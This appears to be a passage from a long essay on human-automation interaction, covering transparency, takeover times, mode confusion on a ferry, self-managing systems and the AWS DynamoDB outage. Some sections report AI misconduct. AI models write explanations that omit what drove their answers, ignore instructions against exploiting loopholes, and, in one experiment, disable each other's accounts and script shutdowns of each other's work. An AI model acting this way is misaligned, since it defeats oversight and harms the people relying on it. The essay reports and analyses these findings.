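The evidence is mixed, and some of the benefits aren't the ones a safety engineer would most want. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) reports an experiment with 131 students and a similar vehicle task. The software's recommendation was right 75% of the time. In the more transparent version, graphs showed which conditions, such as rain, the software took into account and how it calculated each score.

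With more transparency, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and reject 60% of wrong advice. Over 100 missions, with the software right in 75, they make 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. If transparency raises the 80% to 88% but doesn't change the 60%, they make 81 correct decisions, but they still accept wrong advice in 10 missions.

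One possible reason is that the display made some errors hard to see. When the software failed to account for the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, so the students had to notice that it was missing. A screen that listed every condition and marked the ones the software had left out might have worked better. The aid's reliability may matter too. In an earlier experiment that the 2024 study cites, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable, perhaps because they had less reason to check.

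Half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw how confident the software was, either "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%). This made no overall difference. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer. The confidence ratings changed how often they agreed with the software but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. A doctor who learns only that the software is "somewhat confident" doesn't know what to check. A warning that one blood sample may be faulty would be more useful, because the doctor could order another.

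*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes tests with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. They used an aid that gave advice on keeping aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an additional display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. They coped much better with this first failure and also had better situation awareness. The side view added data about the traffic, which the ordinary radar showed only from above, so the benefit may have come from that data and not from any insight into the aid's reasoning. The result still suggests that designers should show people the data they need to check the advice.

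Seeing what automation is doing doesn't always help professional operators perform better. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of small automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and showing its activity didn't produce the same benefit. AI agents are more like this procedural automation than like interlocks, so their designers can't assume that showing an agent's activity will improve operators' performance.

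### Workload and too much information

The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues also shows why the amount of information is a poor guide to how hard a display is to use. One group saw no extra information. A second saw the system's final score for each vehicle, and a third saw the scores and how the system had calculated them:

| Measure | No extra information | Scores only | Scores and calculations |
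| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 |

Showing scores without their calculations worked worst. To check a score, people presumably had to redo the sum themselves, while the fullest display let them compare each step with the map. Extra information improved the choice of vehicle only when the system also made a recommendation, but the difference between having and not having a recommendation was too uncertain to show that the benefit depends on it.

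Other studies found no effect on workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret what an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested displays for a robot that accompanies soldiers and found no significant differences in workload or situation awareness.

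Reviews of transparency research reach different conclusions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to help, though results varied a lot. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) pooled ten studies statistically and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average. These results are compatible, because most studies can show a benefit while the average effect remains too uncertain to distinguish from zero. "Transparency" also covers everything from a side view of aircraft to a paragraph of text, so a single average may not be very informative.

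Operators can learn some information in training instead of seeing it on the screen. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people followed an imperfect collision-avoidance aid more often and performed better if the instructions had explained which factors the aid used.

### Freezing the simulation

Operators can feel well informed and be wrong, so asking them whether they understand a system is not a good test. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) describes a way to test what they know. The operator works in a simulator, which stops without warning at a random moment. The screens go blank, the operator answers a few questions about the situation, and the researchers compare the answers with what was true when the simulation stopped.

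One of the questions in the air traffic experiments was "what is the relative altitude of SQ 459?" That tests knowledge of the traffic. To test a display's transparency, some questions have to be about the automation. For the dose software, they might be:

- **State.** What dose is this patient getting now?
- **Reasons.** Which result led to the proposed change?
- **Next action.** What will happen at 17:00 if you do nothing?
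- **Uncertainty.** Which result would you repeat before relying on this?

If each question has four possible answers, someone who guesses will get 25% right. A score of 70% therefore means knowing about (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the answers. Separate scores for the four kinds are more useful than a total because they show which part of the screen to change.

The blank screens prevent people from looking up the answers, but a doctor who doesn't remember a result may still be safe if they know exactly where to find it. Researchers can also leave the display on and measure how quickly people find the answer.

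Good answers don't guarantee good performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found only a moderate link between situation awareness and task performance. A thorough test should therefore include an unexpected fault, such as a kidney result from the wrong patient, and record whether the operator notices it, how long that takes and what they do next.

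### When the explanation isn't the reason

In the vehicle experiments, the graphs came from the calculation that produced the recommendation, so an error in the calculation changed the graph. Many AI systems don't work like this. A large neural network learns its behaviour from data, and a language model that explains its own answer generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation can be plausible without being *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer.

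Suppose the dose software has learned to recommend lower doses on one ward because most of its patients are frail. It recommends 250 mg for a new patient there and gives the patient's low kidney results as the reason. The doctor checks the results, confirms that they are low, and approves the dose. But the software would have recommended the same dose if the patient's kidneys had been healthy, so the kidney results don't explain its recommendation.

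To detect when a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, researchers can change one part of the input at a time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to how the model reached its answer.

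Another 2025 study by Anthropic traced the computations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

Written reasoning can still be useful despite those results. A model can use a hint or add two small numbers without writing anything down, but harder problems may force it to work through intermediate steps in text. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when models needed to write out such steps, they had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, unless they had substantial help. An operator should therefore put more weight on reasoning that the model needed to reach its answer than on a justification it wrote afterwards,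 although the two can look the same on a screen.

Explanations can also affect people in ways unrelated to faithfulness. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, but didn't reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study suggesting that language models' explanations can increase people's trust without making their decisions more accurate.

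A safer design for the dose software would rely less on the software's explanations of its recommendations. The screen can show the original kidney results, which the doctor can judge without knowing how the software works. The software can also run the case again with normal kidney results and display the dose it would then recommend. If the dose is still 250 mg, the kidney results weren't the reason for it, even if the explanation cites them. This check has limits, because several inputs may matter together and an altered case may be unlike any real patient. But it tests what the software does, and the doctor can understand the result in a few seconds.

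## Changing who is in control during operation

The doctor in the dose example authorises every order, however busy the ward is. The division of work could instead change with the circumstances. On a night with three emergencies, the software might make small dose reductions by itself, then go back to requesting authorisation in the morning.

In *adaptive automation*, the system itself changes who is in control during operation, while in *adaptable automation* the operator does, for example with a switch on the screen. In both cases, the software keeps the same structure, unlike software that reconfigures itself.

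### Who should make the change

The argument for adaptive automation, in which the software changes the division of work, is that overloaded people need help most but have the least attention to spare for arranging it. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation won't stop to change settings. The argument for adaptable automation, in which the person makes the changes, is that the doctor keeps authority over the division of work and can predict it. Software that changes it unasked gives the doctor one more thing to keep track of.

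Experiments support both letting the system decide when to switch control and letting the person decide. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006) used a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control while participants also monitored gauges and managed resources. Bailey and colleagues used participants' brain signals to control the switching in one arrangement and had participants do it themselves in the other. People who did their own switching managed the resources worse and reported a higher workload, perhaps because deciding when to switch was an extra task.

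A 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues found that, under high stress, people with adaptable automation used more active strategies and were more confident than people with adaptive automation, according to Jessica Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*.

One compromise is for the software to offer help and wait for the operator to accept, which works only if there is time for an answer. Another is for the software to add help by itself but get the operator's agreement before withdrawing any. Withdrawing help is usually riskier than adding it, because it gives the operator extra work at a moment they didn't choose.

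### What sets off a change

Adaptive automation needs a trigger, and each kind can misfire:

| Trigger | Example | How it can misfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | An alarm in a plant switches routine controls to automatic | The crew was coping, or the designers never listed this emergency |
| Measured performance | The autopilot takes over when a pilot strays from the course | The pilot was flying around a storm |
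| Physiological signs | A fast heartbeat suggests overload | The operator has just run up the stairs |
| Model of the operator | Software adds up the expected workload of the current tasks | The operator is more tired than the model assumes |
| Location | The car returns control before a motorway exit | The map is out of date |

Performance triggers also respond only after performance has dropped, and they can feel like a reprimand to the operator. Johnson cites experiments in which they sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or adaptable automation.

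Physiological triggers can detect a problem correctly and still lead to the wrong response. De Winter and colleagues mention a car that might switch back to manual driving if it detects that the driver is distracted, which would give control to someone who isn't looking at the road. It would be safer to warn the driver first, and to slow down if the driver doesn't respond.

Location is the most predictable trigger for a handover. *When there is no rush to take over* examines handovers at freeway exits, where the car can make its takeover request in several stages because the exit is known in advance. Staged requests don't help with a hazard that isn't on the map.

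A system also needs a rule for when to stop helping. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) include mechanisms that end an adaptation in their classification of triggers, as well as those that start one.

### One threshold or two

Suppose software measures an operator's workload once a minute on a scale from 0 to 100. It helps during the next minute if the reading is 70 or more, and its help lowers the workload by 15 points. Because a single threshold turns the help on and off, the software withdraws when its help brings the reading below 70. The workload then rises again, and the help resumes.

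The remedy is to use two thresholds, a design that engineers call *hysteresis*. For example, the software could start helping at 70 but stop only when the reading falls to 50:

| Minute | Workload without help | Reading with one threshold | Reading with two thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65 | 65 (help off) | 65 (help off) |
| 2 | 75 | 75 (help off) | 75 (help off) |
| 3 | 75 | 60 (help on) | 60 (help on) |
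| 4 | 75 | 75 (help off) | 60 (help on) |
| 5 | 75 | 60 (help on) | 60 (help on) |
| 6 | 60 | 60 (help off) | 45 (help on) |
| 7 | 60 | 60 (help off) | 60 (help off) |

The single threshold causes four changes of control and the pair causes two. To prevent control from switching back and forth while the operator's tasks stay the same, the gap between the thresholds (20 here) must be larger than the effect of the help (15). If each reading can be wrong by up to 2 points either way, the gap must be more than 15 + 2 × 2 = 19, so 20 is just enough.

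A wider gap between the thresholds isn't always better, because it keeps the help on after the operator could manage without it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator within a band of proper workload, which means reducing the help when things get quieter. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), on air traffic control, notes that lowering the upper threshold makes control change more often, which affects workload and whether controllers accept the system.

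### Handing over the wheel

When a car returns control to a driver who has been reading, the handover has five steps:

1. **Request.** The car sounds a tone and displays a message.
2. **Attention.** The driver looks up at the road.
3. **Understanding.** The driver sees that the lane is closed ahead and that a lorry is alongside.
4. **Action.** The driver puts the book down, takes the wheel and brakes.
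5. **Stabilisation.** The driver settles the car at a safe speed behind the lorry.

The steps can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding why. Haptic shared control avoids most of them because the driver is already steering.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and detects the closed lane 150 m ahead. It will get there in 150 / 30 = 5 seconds. A driver who needs 6 seconds to take over would be too late, however good the warning is, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

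To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a steady deceleration of v² / (2d). If it brakes immediately, it needs 900 / 300 = 3 m/s², which is firm but not violent. If it first waits 3 seconds for the driver, it has 60 m left and needs 7.5 m/s², which is hard braking even on a dry road and may be impossible on a wet one. The car should therefore start braking when it asks the driver to take over. After 6 seconds at 3 m/s², it would be down to 12 m/s with 24 m to go. The driver could then take over or let the car finish stopping.

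### How long drivers take

*Takeover time* usually means the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first real input, such as turning the wheel by 2 degrees. It therefore excludes the time the driver then needs to stabilise the vehicle. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

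Comparisons within the studies show how the driver's activity and the warning affect the time:

| Condition | Compared with | Difference in average takeover time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a handheld device | Not holding one | 1.33 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s longer |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| Warning by sound | Visual warning only | 1.41 s shorter |
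| Warning by vibration | Visual warning only | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 s shorter |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s longer |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The result for handheld devices has better support and a simple physical explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

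The last row means that takeover times partly measure how much of a hurry people are in. In one experiment, drivers braked after 0.87 seconds on average when they saw a red stop sign. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Presumably they could have been much quicker but had no reason to hurry.

Safety also depends on the slowest drivers. If 95 drivers in 100 take 3 seconds and 5 take 8, the average is 3.25 seconds, but the five slow drivers would reach the closed lane before taking over. Such drivers can be missing from the published averages, which exclude participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a generally safe amount of notice.

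Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*. They found that takeover requests were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times. Heavier traffic was also associated with shorter times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer with traffic than without. Traffic could plausibly shorten takeover times by making drivers more alert, or lengthen them by giving drivers more to check.

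Shorter takeover times were also associated with harder braking and steering, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. The most dangerous situations also demand the quickest response, so this doesn't prove that hurrying caused the crashes. Even so, a short takeover time is a poor target for designers, because a driver who yanks the wheel after two seconds scores better than one who checks the mirrors first.

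Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that giving drivers too little time to take over compromises safety and comfort, while giving them too much can make them less alert. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a limited buffer, based on a simulator experiment with three traffic densities and three activities other than driving. With a 3-second buffer, a driver who needs 6 seconds would get 9. At 30 m/s, the car would have to detect the problem 270 m ahead, so this can work for a motorway exit but not for a lane closure that the car detects at 150 m.

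### Mode confusion on a ferry

A *mode* is a setting that determines what the automation does and how it responds to the controls. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. An action that would be right in the assumed mode can then be dangerous.

On 9 January 2013 the ferry Seastreak Wall Street hit a pier in Manhattan at about 12 knots. Of the 331 people on board, 80 were hurt, four of them seriously. The US National Transportation Safety Board tested the propulsion system and found no fault. Its report, *Allision of the Passenger Vessel Seastreak Wall Street with Pier 11* (2014), attributes the captain's loss of control to confusion about the mode.

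The ferry had propellers with adjustable blades, whose angle determined whether they pushed the ferry forwards or backwards. In the normal mode, called Combinator, each lever controlled both the engine speed and the blade angle. In Backup mode, the lever controlled only the engine speed, and the captain had to set the angle with buttons:

| Lever position | Combinator mode | Backup mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
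| Forward | Engine speeds up, blades push forwards | Engine speeds up, blades stay as they are |
| Zero | Engine idles, blades go to neutral | Engine idles, blades stay as they are |
| Astern | Engine speeds up, blades push backwards | Engine speeds up, blades stay as they are |

About 15 minutes before the accident, the captain felt a vibration and switched to Backup mode to check the propellers. He told investigators that he then switched back. The ferry did not record which mode it was in, but its engine data matched Backup mode for the rest of the trip, and the NTSB concluded that he had not switched back.

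The captain began to slow the ferry about 90 seconds before the impact. He moved from the centre of the bridge to the controls on the right, where he could see the pier better, and pressed a button to transfer control there. Then he pulled the levers astern. Because the blades were still set to push forwards, the ferry sped up from 9 knots to about 14 in eight seconds. It hit the pier 40 seconds later.

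According to the NTSB, the transfer had worked, but the captain thought it had failed. He pressed the button again, tried full astern, went back to the centre controls and tried the levers there, and was returning to the right-hand controls when the ferry hit. Because he had changed stations so close to the pier, he had a plausible but wrong explanation for the ferry's behaviour and hardly any time to think of another.

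The captain had trained the company's other captains on this system, but the panel made his mistake easy to miss. Each side had 11 working buttons with identical small red lights, several of which were normally lit. An alarm sounded when Backup mode came on, but after someone silenced it, no further sound warned that the mode was still active. The NTSB recommended clear displays and alerts to remind operators. It also criticised the company's procedures, which didn't specify where a captain should complete the transfer. Nor did they call for help from the mate, who was on the bridge and could have pressed the emergency stop buttons.

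The accident weakens the argument that people can keep track of changes they make themselves. The captain had chosen Backup mode, but 15 minutes later he was wrong about which mode was on. A lever that wouldn't move astern in Backup mode might have been a better reminder than another light, because he would have felt it when he tried to move the lever.

A mode can also change as a side effect of another action. Before Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, the pilot pulled the thrust levers to idle to counteract an unwanted climb. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the automatic throttle then switched to a mode called HOLD. The NTSB listed the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the causes of the crash.

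### Does adaptive automation help?

Johnson pooled 35 studies, published since 2000, of tasks relevant to industry. They compared automation that changed during operation with fixed automation or manual control. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
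| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not stated |

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.35 means that the average person with changing automation did better than about 64% of people without it, which is a useful but modest gain. The safety result comes mostly from indirect measures, such as situation awareness and responses to simulated failures, because laboratory studies can rarely measure accidents.

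Triggers that used the operator's state gave the largest benefits, followed by those that used events and then those that used performance. The paper gives no separate effect sizes for the triggers, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of trigger matters. Johnson also recommends that the system show why it has changed mode and let people override it quickly. This fits what happened on the ferry.

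Johnson also doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied. The pool includes systems in which the operator made the changes, so the averages can't show whether adaptive automation is better than adaptable automation. The comparison group mixes fixed automation with manual work, so some of the reduction in workload may come simply from having automation.

The evidence on skills is even weaker. Only two studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson nevertheless concludes that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills, but two short-term tests with mixed results can't establish that.

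### Testing the automation against a simulated driver

Experiments can compare only a few designs with a limited number of people. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, November 2025) proposes a way to check designs before anyone builds them. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment. The paper's example is a car following another on a single-lane road.

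Hajnorouzi and colleagues start with a simulated driver, a program that imitates how people perceive, remember and decide. A learning algorithm feeds it sequences of gaps to the car in front and records how it accelerates or brakes. The algorithm uses these responses to build a much simpler model of the driver with 13 internal states. Each state has a response to each of four gap sizes, which makes 52 transitions. The researchers built the model of the cars by hand.

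The next step treats driving as a game in which the automation makes some moves and the rest come from the driver, the car in front and sensor errors. Software searches for a strategy that keeps the cars from colliding whatever the other side does within the model. If no such strategy exists, the designers give the automation more power and search again, looking for a level of automation that is sufficient for safety. For example, a version that can only warn the driver might fail where one that can also brake succeeds.

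In their example, the successful strategy has three modes. The automation does not intervene when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. The design also has separate thresholds for stepping in and handing back control, as in the workload example. In one step, the simulated driver chose to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the automation braked at 1 m/s² instead.

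The guarantee applies only to the models. The 13-state driver model always responds to the same sequence of gaps in the same way, unlike real drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues plan to test each strategy against the full simulated driver and use any failures to improve the simple model, but they haven't done this yet, and they haven't tested the method with people.

In one step of their published simulation log, the simulated driver brakes at 2 m/s² while the car accelerates at 1 m/s², even though the active mode should leave the driver's choice unchanged. This mismatch is unexplained. It may only be a delay between the decision and its effect, but a designer would want to know whether it is before relying on the guarantee.

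## Systems that reconfigure and repair themselves

Adaptive automation moves work between a person and a machine without changing the machine itself. A *self-managing system* changes itself to meet goals that people have set, for example by starting new servers, replacing a faulty component or rewriting its settings. People don't approve each change and often aren't watching when it happens.

The idea took its modern form at IBM, which warned in 2001 that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the company's answer, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Administrators would set the system's goals, and the system would work out how to meet them.

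### Four kinds of self-management

Kephart and Chess divide the work into four parts:

- **Self-configuration.** A new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to it.
- **Self-optimisation.** The system keeps tuning its own settings. A large database may have hundreds, and few people know how to set them.
- **Self-healing.** The system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults.
- **Self-protection.** The system defends itself against attacks and spreading failures, and acts on early warnings.

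In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, so the system goes back to the old version. It then uses log files and a map of how the modules depend on each other to work out which one caused the errors, and sends a report to a programmer. Self-healing in this case means returning to a working state, while a person still fixes the bug.

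Kephart and Chess expected systems to become self-managing gradually. Software would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later make and carry out the lower-level decisions itself. This progression roughly follows the four stages of automation and ends in supervisory control, with administrators giving instructions very infrequently.

### A loop that adds servers

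A self-managing system has a managed part, which does the useful work, and a managing part, which runs a control loop around it. The loop has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that draw on shared knowledge, so engineers call it MAPE-K.

Suppose a website runs on ten servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. Its owner wants to keep the servers at or below 70% of capacity as cheaply as possible. Demand reaches 900 requests a second and is growing by 30 every minute. A new server takes five minutes to start.

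1. **Monitor.** The loop counts 900 requests a second on ten servers, a load of 90%.
2. **Analyse.** The load is above the 70% goal, and demand will reach about 1,050 by the time any new server is ready.
3. **Plan.** At 70 requests per server, 1,050 requests need 15 servers, so the site needs five more.
4. **Execute.** The loop starts five servers and sends them traffic once they are running.

The shared knowledge includes the goal, a server's capacity and startup time, and any changes still in progress, which are easy to forget. A minute later, the forecast has risen to 1,080 requests, which need 16 servers, but only ten are running. If the loop has recorded that five more are starting, it orders one. Otherwise it orders six, and the owner pays for 21 servers.

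### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing resources to other companies. One of its products is DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services also use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many to update by hand, so AWS automated the updates.

A program called the Planner regularly wrote a plan that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong on the night of 19 October:

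1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere, then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reached the database's main address in northern Virginia and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
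5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every numerical address from the record.
6. With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up the database's address did not get one. The automation could recover from many kinds of fault, but it could not repair this one. The system ran three copies of the Enactor in case one failed, which also allowed two Enactors to interfere with each other.

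Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am. By 1:15 they had temporary fixes in place, which also repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the job. They restored the DNS records by 2:25.

That exposed a second failure. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage and now tried to reconnect to them all. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14. This part of the system recovered by 5:28.

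A third problem followed because new servers came into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks on them alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, kept removing good capacity and putting it back. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, which restored all the healthy capacity, and they switched it on again at 2:09 pm. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

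### Stating a goal without a loophole

Kephart and Chess predicted that self-management would reduce human error but "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in the goals. Suppose the website's owner asks for an average response time below 200 milliseconds at the lowest cost. Of every 1,000 requests, 900 take 100 milliseconds and 100 take 2,000, so the average is 290. The loop could add servers, but refusing the 100 slow requests would bring the average down to 100 milliseconds at no extra cost.

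The owner can close this loophole by also requiring that 99.9% of requests succeed, but then the loop might return blank pages that count as successes. No list of requirements is certain to be complete, but designers can keep the essential requirements separate from the one they want to optimise, so that the system can't trade one for the other. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes a sensor network that works this way. Its software rules out configurations that exceed limits on lost data and delay, then picks the remaining one that uses the least energy.

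Goals can also conflict. If the budget covers 12 servers but the load limit requires 15, the system should report the conflict and offer alternatives, as Kephart and Chess recommended for overloads. They also warned that an attacker who altered a high-level goal would gain much more influence than one who altered a single setting.

An instruction not to exploit loopholes is a weak safeguard when an AI model does the planning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes don't follow such instructions even when their written reasoning mentions them. Withholding a permission from the model is safer than relying on it to follow a rule.

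### Loops that work against each other

Suppose the website has a second loop that blocks attacks. When a popular product goes on sale, demand jumps from 1,000 to 3,000 requests a second. The security loop misclassifies the surge as an attack and blocks 2,500 of them. The scaling loop measures only the remaining 500 and cuts the site from 15 servers to eight. Then the security loop detects no further sign of an attack and stops blocking requests, so 3,000 a second reach servers that can handle only 800.

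In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) gives a similar example and proposes hysteresis as a remedy. A loop would reverse a decision only if doing so improved its objective by at least a minimum amount, which would space out the changes. Using two thresholds for an operator's workload applies the same principle. Goujon presents this as an untested design and notes that it can't prevent oscillation if the loops react too late.

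It probably wouldn't prevent this failure either, because the apparent fall in demand is so large that any sensible threshold would allow the cut. The scaling loop needs to receive data on the blocked requests and count them as demand until the security loop confirms an attack.

Stability is harder to guarantee when the components learn. Each one adapts to the others while they adapt to it, and Kephart and Chess point out that nothing ensures they will settle into stable behavior. AI agents built on the same model add another difficulty because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Limiting the number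 of requests from each agent would help reduce this flooding.

But limits and delays can't reconcile incompatible goals. Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents asked for a person to step in. Only someone with authority over all three agents could say which language the owner wanted, so every component of a self-managing system needs an owner who can settle such conflicts.

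### How fast and how far a system may change itself

After the outage, AWS announced a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The right limit depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose a site has 100 servers and needs at least 60, and a faulty health check starts reporting healthy servers as broken. If engineers need 50 minutes to find the cause, as they did with the DNS fault, the load balancer can safely remove at most 40 servers in that time, or eight every ten minutes.

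The limit also slows removal when the health check is right. If 30 servers really failed at once, the loop would remove eight immediately but take half an hour to remove the rest, and customers would get errors in the meantime. A second, independent test could justify faster removal.

Limits on what a system may do on its own usually depend on risk. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (Esposito, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent carry out low-risk actions, such as cleaning up logs, and medium-risk ones, such as adding memory. High-risk actions, such as system upgrades, count towards an "autonomic threshold". When a plan reaches it, the agent stops and calls a person. Esposito and colleagues haven't tested the design. They also suggest that a language model could judge the risk, but if the model underestimated it, a dangerous plan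 would get through.

Another weakness of fixed categories is that the risk of an action depends on when it is taken. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the example of returning a healthy server to an older version, which can reduce capacity just as demand rises. It argues that in automatic repair, deciding whether an action is safe enough to run is harder than thinking of one. According to Mahdavi Hezavehi, most methods for choosing a change consider its expected benefit and some also consider its cost, but very few estimate its risk while the system is running.

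Whether people can undo a change matters at least as much as what kind of change it is. Goujon would require human approval for every irreversible action, even minor ones, and *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends audit trails that allow the system to return to a known good state.

### Testing a system that will change after release

A system with ten settings and four possible values for each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, configurations. Testing each one for a minute would take two years and cover only one pattern of traffic. Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as the real one.

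They suggested testing a new component in place, next to an established one that does a similar job. For example, a new scaling loop could receive the website's real traffic figures and propose changes for a month while the old loop controlled the servers, so the owner could compare the two. This is safe, but it doesn't show how the new loop's decisions would affect the traffic it measures next. The natural next step is to let the new loop control a few servers.

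Tests also go out of date when the system changes. The research roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-testing as a separate loop in which the system would monitor for changes, work out which tests they affect, write new ones and run them. Li and colleagues knew of only one directly relevant language-model study, and it dealt with updating old tests when programmers change the code.

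Recovery needs testing too. When the database came back, the software that managed AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to all of them at once and failed. AWS is now building tests for that situation.

### Explaining a change nobody saw

An operator who arrives in the morning and finds 15 servers instead of ten needs to know why. A live display no longer helps, so the system has to keep a record. For the website, one entry might read:

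| Item | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement | 900 requests a second on ten servers at 20:14 |
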